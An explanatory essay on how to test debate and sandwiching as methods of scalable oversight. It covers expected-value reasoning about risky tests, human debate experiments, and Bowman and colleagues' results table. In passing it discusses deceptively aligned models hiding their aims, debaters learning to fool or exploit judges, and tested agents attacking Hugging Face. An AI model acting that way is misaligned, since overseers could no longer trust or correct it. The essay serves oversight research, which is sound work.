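Whether debate is worth testing depends heavily on Cohen's condition that debate is not itself dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test uses resources worth 2 and has a 10 per cent chance of a success worth 100. The expected gain is 10, so the test is worth 8 overall. If the test also has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 10 and the test is worth −2. The test stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.08 per cent, and nobody can estimate the danger of a new AI system that precisely.

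With the same numbers, finding out first whether debate would work is worth more if the test might cause a disaster. Suppose a study could settle the question for certain. If the test is harmless, the study only saves the cost of tests that would fail, which is 2 in nine cases out of ten, so it is worth 1.8. If the test might cause a disaster, a developer without the study should not run it. With the study, the developer can run the test only in the one case in ten where debate works, and gain 100 minus the cost of 2 and the expected loss of 10, or 88. The study is then worth 8.8, nearly five times as much.

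This assumes the danger is the same whether or not debate works. Christiano thinks training becomes dangerous when the overseer can't follow the debaters, which is also when debate fails. If all the danger came from failed protocols, the study would be worth 9.8.

A failed test can also be valuable if it lets researchers move to a better method. If that move is worth 5 and the test fails nine times in ten, it adds 4.5 on average, so the dangerous test is worth 2.5 instead of −2. But the people running the test could have been developing other methods. If that work would have been worth 3, the test is worth −0.5. A developer should also ask whether a safer test would provide the same information.

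### Testing weak systems first

The loss of 10,000 is possible only if the debaters are capable enough to cause it. A test can still do harm, as when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. But a developer can learn about debate from much weaker systems. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) recommends practising on models that know more than some people about a subject but can't cause a catastrophe. She wants researchers to meet serious problems while they have time to study them, rather than while they are rushing to fix failures and worrying about competitors.

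Weak models may not show the deceptive alignment that worries Christiano, and Cotra concedes that her projects are not designed to reveal it. She expects milder forms of treachery to appear first, in models researchers can study safely, and she thinks much of the risk comes from more ordinary failures. Her expectation could be wrong if models learn to hide their aims before they do anything researchers would notice.

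Small tests could also do harm by attracting money to AI in general. Cotra estimated in 2021 that total spending on AI was about 100 times spending on this kind of alignment work. Each dollar spent on alignment work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it speeds up alignment work. She thought this unlikely, but accepted that exciting demonstrations attract investors more than written arguments do.

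### Debates between people

Researchers can also test debate without any AI. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge. AI systems could not yet argue well in ordinary language, and Irving and Askell wanted to find out whether people are good enough judges without waiting for AI to improve. They suspected that debate would make judges above some threshold of ability more accurate, but that debaters would learn to exploit the biases of judges below it.

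A good test question is hard to find. The researchers must know the answer, but the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must still be able to check some facts. The full argument should be too long for one debater to write out, because otherwise the opponent adds nothing.

Irving and Askell had tried a game that met most of these conditions. Two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, one pixel that each of them chose. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But the judge could also identify the liar by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, since people find it hard to invent details that quickly. An AI might not find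 this hard, so honest players' wins in this game are only weak evidence about AI debaters.

The researchers also tried debates between experts. In one, on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the liar, because the honest debater never noticed a misunderstanding about the question. In the next, about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions during the debate, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. Two informal debates prove very little, but the first exposed a fault in the format that the researchers could fix.

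The experiment by Michael and colleagues, in which judges were right 84 per cent of the time, was a much larger test of this kind. Samuel Bowman, who worked on it, said in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the team recruited many members of New York University's debate team, who came in for several hours a week over several months. Judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6 or 7 per cent of the questions, and Bowman saw no easy way to lower that figure. Debate led to better verdicts than consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter, because a judge facing a single adviser had to ask many more questions to avoid missing something.

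### Sandwiching

Cotra's proposal, called sandwiching, tests a whole method of oversight. Researchers choose a task at which a model could outperform one group of people but not experts. The less capable group then tries to get expert-level work from the model without the experts' help. For example, people who can't program might try to get good programs from a model by having it explain its code or debate a copy of itself. Researchers then compare the results with what the experts would have accepted.

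Sandwiching measures whether an overseer is competitive with the system it oversees. That system can be far behind other projects' models, so a developer can run the test cheaply on an old model. Cotra also asks researchers to show that the method would not need much more human work if the model were 10 or 100 times larger. A method that failed this requirement could work well in a small test and still be too expensive for a leading developer.

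*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version of the experiment. People answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, which they could question freely. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes to consult the story.

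| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, without the model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

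On the exam questions, the model alone was no more accurate than a person alone, but people scored 18 percentage points higher with its help. A system can give useful answers without being better than its user, as long as the user can combine its knowledge with their own judgement. Voting with the model's help closed half the gap between the best result without such teamwork and the experts' estimated score on the exam questions, and about 70 per cent of the gap on the story questions.

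The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people counted in each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task because those two participants had scored 84 and 89 per cent alone and did not need the model's help. They also told participants the right answer after each question, which is impossible when supervising a system on questions without known answers. The participants only chatted with the model, so the results provide a baseline for debate to beat but no evidence about debate itself.

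People were also too sure of their answers. When the combined vote reached 99 per cent confidence, the highest possible, it was right only 81 per cent of the time on the exam questions and 88 per cent on the stories. This is a problem for Cohen's plan, because a developer who tinkers until the judges feel confident would stop too early.

The full version of sandwiching allows for this mistake. The non-experts adjust the model until they are convinced that it works, and the experts then check whether it does. If it doesn't, researchers revise the method and start again. Bowman and colleagues want to end up with methods that work on the first attempt without this check, because no expert will be able to check systems that are better than every expert. Developers therefore have to refine the methods while experts can still catch the failures.

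A commenter on Cotra's proposal estimated an 80 per cent chance that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem across many subjects without a major advance in theory. The commenter compared the problem to a business owner who knows nothing about law working with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. People have faced this problem for centuries, yet an owner who is also a legal expert would usually still get a much better contract. Cotra replied that attempts to solve the problem could themselves lead to the missing advance. Matching the legal expert is also a high standard. Most owners would get a better contract with a lawyer than without one, so a method can be useful even if it falls short of expert performance.

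### What failed tests have taught

Failed tests have already changed how researchers design debates. Trial debates between people revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and theorists then designed new protocols to prevent them. After null results with some judges, Elasky and colleagues recommended comparing the critic with the judge before relying on debate. Kenton and colleagues limited how much critics could write after the critics learned to fool the judge.

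Irving and Askell argue that an early failure gives people time to switch to another method or to slow down dangerous development through policy. They also think a failure may be easier to believe than a success. They expect alignment to get harder as AI becomes more capable, so a method that fails with weak systems will probably fail with strong ones, while one that works with weak systems may still fail as they improve.

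Suppose a protocol has a 10 per cent chance of working with advanced AI, and a small test passes 90 per cent of the protocols that would work and 30 per cent of those that would not. Passing the test raises that chance to only 25 per cent, but failing lowers it to less than 2 per cent. A developer could reasonably drop a protocol after one failure, but would need much more evidence before relying on one that passed.

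That calculation is about one protocol, but people often draw conclusions about debate in general. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one of ten versions of debate works, and otherwise none does. If researchers test one version and correctly find that it fails, the chance that another works is still about 47 per cent. Experiments with judges also give reason for caution about generalising from one version. Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4, according to Kenton and colleagues' review of earlier work. Anyone who had tested only GPT-4 might have blamed debate for the weakness of its debaters. Elasky and colleagues add that studies are difficult to compare directly because their protocols, tasks and judges differ so much.

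Weak debaters can also make debate look better than it is. Experts may only have practice at telling the truth, so an honest debater might beat them when they argue dishonestly but still lose to an AI trained to lie well. Irving and Askell therefore want to train the debaters before testing the judge, which makes each experiment slower and more expensive. If researchers change the task, they may have to train the debaters again.

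More capable AI could make judging easier or harder. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. Tests on small models can't show which effect will be stronger in much larger ones. Bowman raises a similar doubt about human judges. He plans to train them on subjects where researchers know the answers, then rely on them for harder, less familiar questions. He says whether their skill will transfer is a big open question, and he suspects people may have blind spots that no amount of training removes.

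Irving and Askell suggest that if one form of debate is reliably better than another in tests, it could remain better with future systems, even if neither form's measured accuracy stays the same. This would help a developer choose between protocols, but not decide whether the better one is safe to rely on.

Tinkering also makes a successful test less convincing. If a developer tries 20 useless protocols and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. Developers can reduce this problem by saving some test questions until they have finished adjusting the protocol. They should also decide beforehand what result would make them give up, because they could otherwise keep trying new versions indefinitely.
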